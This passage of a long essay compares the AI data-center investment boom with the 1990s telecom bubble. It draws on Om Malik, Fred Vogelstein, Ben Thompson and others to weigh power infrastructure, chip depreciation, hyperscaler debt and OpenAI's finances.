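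The shortage of power delays new data centers, so customers keep renting old chips. But it also gives owners with limited electricity a reason to replace old chips early, since newer ones do more work with the same power. That reason would weaken in a crash, when electricity would probably be easier to get.

The power connections may be the most useful thing a crash leaves behind. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how, for two decades, data centers took over electrical infrastructure from closed American factories. The first data center Google operated was across from a former aluminum plant. Another user could similarly take over a bankrupt AI site with a large grid connection, even if its chips were scrap and its racks were the wrong size. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that investors might lose heavily while utilities and infrastructure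 funds buy cheap assets for the next phase of growth.

It's less clear how much would come up for sale. Google got its bargains because so many carriers were broke. Much of today's capacity belongs to hyperscalers, which have other businesses and could hold on to it. Malik noted that Google and Meta now build subsea cables for their own use and sell only the excess. The neoclouds are more likely to be forced to sell, as are any developers that borrowed heavily. TechCentral.ie reported that Morgan Stanley estimated data center spending would reach nearly $3 trillion by 2028, with private credit funding roughly half. Lenders could therefore end up owning a good deal of the capacity.

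### Would cheaper AI cause a glut?

Better software could somewhat reduce the need for AI chips, as better optics did for fiber. In February 2025, Malik (2025) wrote about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model at low cost. He concluded that developers could make high-performing models without the most advanced and expensive hardware, and that most real-world applications didn't need the best models. He saw this as an opening for new products, though it is less welcome for anyone who has just borrowed to buy the most expensive hardware.

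Whether more efficient software leads to a glut depends on how much more AI people use as it gets cheaper. If software improvements cut the computing needed for each answer by 90 percent, customers have to ask for ten times as many answers to keep the same chips busy. Telecom carriers' traffic grew quickly too, but not always enough to make up for falling prices.

Demand for AI seems to have kept up so far. More than a year after DeepSeek's model came out, Malik cited forecasts of $600 billion to $700 billion in hyperscaler capex for 2026, so cheaper AI hadn't persuaded the largest buyers to stop spending. Anthropic's revenue also jumped in early 2026, which is hard to explain unless customers were using much more of its product. AI may differ from telecom here because a person can read only so many web pages in a day, while an agent can use ten times as much computing on the same task and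 often do it better.

Malik made the same bet on bandwidth, that people will find uses for whatever gets cheap. He was right, but the new uses came too late for most of the carriers. An AI company that has to wait as long will also need to replace its chips.

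## Whether AI is a bubble, and where the comparison fails

People who call AI a bubble may mean that investors will lose money, that the technology will disappoint, or that society will end up worse off. One can happen without the others. Many investors in the telecom carriers lost everything, but the internet became at least as useful as they had hoped. The usual financial definition concerns only how investors fare. It describes a bubble as a period in which prices and investment rise far beyond what later earnings can support.

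Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, according to Fortune (2025). American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) accepts that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have value, but questions whether they create enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

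Malik always accepted that the telecom boom had cost investors a fortune, and by 2026 he was suspicious of the money in AI too, though he didn't expect the technology to disappoint. He was less sure how it would affect society. In January 2024 he told Stratechery that AI would eliminate jobs among X-ray technicians, marketing writers and call center workers in India, and admitted he didn't know what those people would do instead. But AI would take those jobs by working well, which is a different problem from job losses in a crash.

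### After the nineties or still in them

Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who conducted the interview, asked Malik where AI stood if it was going through a cycle like the 1990s. "I think we are post-90s," Malik answered. He compared 2023 to 2003, when social software, open source, smartphones and always-on connections were starting to form the next version of the internet. He saw AI chips, better networks and satellite connections coming together in the same way in 2023. He hadn't been so excited in twenty years, and had got up at 2 a.m. that day and spent three hours writing down questions.

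One similarity Malik saw was that open-source AI would help newcomers as free software had helped web startups. In the 1990s, by his account, a new web company had to spend about $2 million on Cisco routers, Sun servers and Microsoft licenses before it could open. Then a free set of programs for running websites let people like him afford to start a business.

This seems to conflict with his remark, in the same interview, that Nvidia and Microsoft were doing what Lucent had done, because Lucent's lending came before the crash and 2003 came after it. Malik was probably comparing the technology to 2003 and the financing to Lucent's. Both claims can then be true, since a technology can be ready for wide use while its suppliers fund their customers too freely.

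Malik's comparison with 2003 suits people who were using AI better than people who were financing it. Networks were cheap in 2003 partly because the people who paid for them had gone bankrupt, as Malik himself argued about Google. No AI crash had happened by 2023, and the best chips were scarce and expensive. Free models made it much cheaper to build a product with AI, but training a leading model still required rich backers.

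Malik's regret over mocking John Doerr's optimism about the internet helps explain why he leaned toward the hopeful date. He told Stratechery that he had been "thinking like a cynical person with a very limited world view". He learned from the dot-com and telecom crashes that the hardest thing to imagine is where a technology could be, rather than where it is, and that even a cynical writer has to try. He remembered the crooks and bad ideas of the 1990s, but Yahoo, eBay and Amazon came out of the same years.

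This is a good reason not to dismiss a new technology, but it's a poor guide to investing in one. Doerr was right about the internet as a whole, but someone who agreed with him in 1999 and bought shares in an online grocer still lost their money. Malik was sometimes too hopeful himself. In the same interview, he expected the Vision Pro, a headset Apple was about to release, to be "the TV of the future". Thompson was nearly as keen, but in late 2025 he wrote that Apple had barely talked about the headset since its launch.

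### Malik's later statements

In November 2025 Fred Vogelstein published the essay *Boom, bubble, bust, boom. Why should AI be different?* in Crazy Stupid Tech, the newsletter he wrote with Malik. He described AI as arguably the biggest technology mania "any of us have ever witnessed", and made clear that the "we" in the essay meant himself and Malik. In a passage reproduced in *Vogelstein on AI* (2025), he said the two had covered the internet bubble 25 years earlier, and that conversations about AI now felt exactly like those of 1999.

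The essay carries Vogelstein's byline, so its wording shouldn't be credited to Malik. But Vogelstein spoke for Malik in it, and it ran in Malik's own newsletter, so Malik probably didn't disagree strongly. If he agreed, he had gone from placing AI just after the crash to placing it just before the crash in less than two years.

That doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind, because the spending had changed so much. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had pledged a record $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI. Vogelstein estimated that AI capital spending and venture investment worldwide already exceeded $600 billion that year, compared with about $360 billion in 2025 dollars for the internet bubble in 1999. He got the 1999 figure by asking ChatGPT to find sources and do the calculations, so it's only a rough guide.

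Vogelstein expected investors to lose money, though he didn't expect the technology to fail. He thought people were good at predicting what a technology would do more than seven to ten years out but terrible at predicting anything sooner, so they invested too much too early. His example was Amazon, which became one of the world's most successful companies, though someone who bought its shares at the peak of the internet bubble waited another decade for a return.

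He predicted that the boom would end in "months, not years", although he allowed that money already committed might keep it going well into 2026. A year later it was still going, and OpenAI's valuation had risen from $500 billion to $852 billion. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, complains in *Premium* (Zitron, 2026) that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. The two are different, but a year's error can be expensive for someone deciding when to sell.

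Under his own name, Malik was more guarded. In February 2026 he wrote that "a lot does not add up" in the headlines about AI investments and valuations. He saw this as an example of a wider change, in which the fastest story gets attention whether or not it's true. In March he pointed out that OpenAI had $25 billion in annualized revenue and 900 million weekly users, but desperately needed billions of dollars more. In May he called the deals that gave Amazon and Google stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic "funny money at present".

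Despite the funny money, Malik expected the hyperscalers to do better than Nvidia in the long run because they had the customers and the networks and were designing their own chips. In the shorter post he published the same day, seven weeks before he died, he asked readers to look beyond "the dollars and the hype machine" and see AI as the latest stage of a process that had already produced the internet, the cloud and mobile phones.

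Malik's confidence in the technology hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but he grew warier of the financing. Neither the interview nor the long May essay lists differences between AI and telecom, but Vogelstein's essay does. Much of the early money for AI came from big technology companies' own cash, and most of the rest came from professional investors, whereas in the 1990s the money came from individual shareholders and indebted startups. Vogelstein still found AI scarier, because more money was at risk and seven companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500.

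### Who gains from a bubble and who pays for it

Thompson also thought AI was a bubble that would almost certainly end in a crash, but he was fairly cheerful about it. In Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, he drew on Carlota Perez, who argued in a 2002 book that railways, electricity and cars had all gone through similar manias. Investors paid for infrastructure that wasn't financially wise to build, and after the crash, other people used it to create profitable businesses. The carriers' fiber fits this pattern well.

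Thompson added an argument from *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, that a bubble helps people coordinate. An online shop is risky when few people are online, and an internet connection is less attractive when there's little to do with it. If enough people believe in the internet at once, they build both, and each makes the other less risky. Virtual reality never had this coordination. Meta's virtual reality division had taken in $10.8 billion since late 2020 against costs of $83.2 billion, and Thompson wondered how much more might have been invented by many startups.

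He worried that AI chips wouldn't last long enough to be much use after a crash. Chip factories and power stations would still be useful, and he thought new electricity supply alone could justify the boom, especially if bankruptcies wiped out the cost of building it.

His argument requires users to gain more than investors lose. Suppose investors spend 100 on a power station that earns them only 40, but its users get another 200 of benefit beyond what they pay. The investors lose 60, and society gains 140. Now suppose they spend 100 on chips that also earn 40 but give users only another 30 of benefit before they wear out. The investors lose the same 60, but society loses 30. Share prices would fall similarly in both cases. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) similarly distinguishes tech bubbles that leave something behind from those that don't.

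Even with the power station, the people who lose the 60 are mostly not the people who gain the 200. *A.I. Mania Looks and Feels Bigger Than the .Com Bubble*, a short reply to Vogelstein, objects that his essay never mentions layoffs or jobs, and that Stratechery and others treat a bubble as merely a sign that something wonderful is being built. The complaint is fair, since telecom workers lost their jobs in the crash while Google got cheap fiber. Zitron goes further, arguing that bubbles only really benefit the wealthiest people. That seems too strong, since anyone who watches video online has gained something from the carriers' mistakes.

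Losses from an AI crash could spread widely. Malik told Stratechery that the index funds holding Americans' retirement savings include the big technology companies, so even people who hate these companies can depend on their share prices. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* (2026), Roger McNamee called the bubble a threat to global financial stability. He was an early investor in Google and Facebook, so he doesn't dislike technology companies on principle.

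### Debt, profits and fraud

Many carriers had no other business to support them when the price of bandwidth collapsed. The hyperscalers have search advertising, online shops and business software, which made large profits before the AI boom. According to LIMS's *AI’s double bubble trouble*, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed the idea that financially strong AI companies would fail as Global Crossing did. He said the people investing in them "are not stupid" and must expect enormous returns. The hyperscalers' profits are a good argument against the comparison, but the investors' intelligence is not, because plenty of clever people bought telecom bonds.

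The hyperscalers' profits no longer cover all their spending, either. Michigan Public (2025) reported that big technology companies' own cash flow would cover only half of the $3 trillion in Morgan Stanley's forecast. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. $300 billion is 43 to 50 percent of the $600 billion to $700 billion of capital spending that Malik cited for 2026. Some of the bonds probably replace older debt, so the share of new construction they pay for may be lower.

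The Bank of England was also worried about how companies were borrowing. Its November report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Meta's data center in Louisiana is one example of this complexity. According to Vogelstein, Meta took only 20 percent of a joint venture, and the private lender Blue Owl arranged $27 billion for it. Meta can use all the computing power but keeps most of the risk off its own balance sheet.

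Lenders could lose money on such projects even if demand for AI keeps rising. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public, warned that if growth in the market merely steadied, companies would soon have overbuilt and their debt would be worthless. "Worthless" is probably an exaggeration for a company like Microsoft, which could repay its bonds from other income. A total loss is more plausible for a data center developer with a single tenant.

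Oracle is somewhere between a hyperscaler and a carrier. It has an old, profitable database business, but Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing* puts its debt at $129.5 billion at the end of May 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion for the fiscal year. Much of that spending was to serve OpenAI.

OpenAI has no older business. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting the costs that the adjustment excludes. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, twice the figure Malik gave in March but roughly the same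 as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two flat months don't disprove that, but a company that loses this much needs fast growth to keep attracting investors.

A slowdown at OpenAI would also hurt the hyperscalers. Ross Sandler of Barclays estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply 73 percent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, according to Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble*. Amazon could lose both customers and still survive on its retail and ordinary cloud businesses. A wave of bankruptcies like telecom's is therefore much less likely among the largest companies, though their AI data centers could still be a bad investment.

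The other obvious difference is that no fraud comparable to WorldCom's false accounts has come to light at the large AI companies. One critic quoted by Michigan Public conceded that this time "companies are not hiding it". Honest figures can still mislead investors who compare a company that counts sales through partners in full with one that counts them in part, though both methods can be legitimate. In September 2026 many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Sources later explained that the number had been adjusted upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

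The lack of a scandal in AI is only mildly reassuring. Telecom would have crashed even without fraud, and WorldCom's fraud came to light only in 2002, two years after the boom ended.
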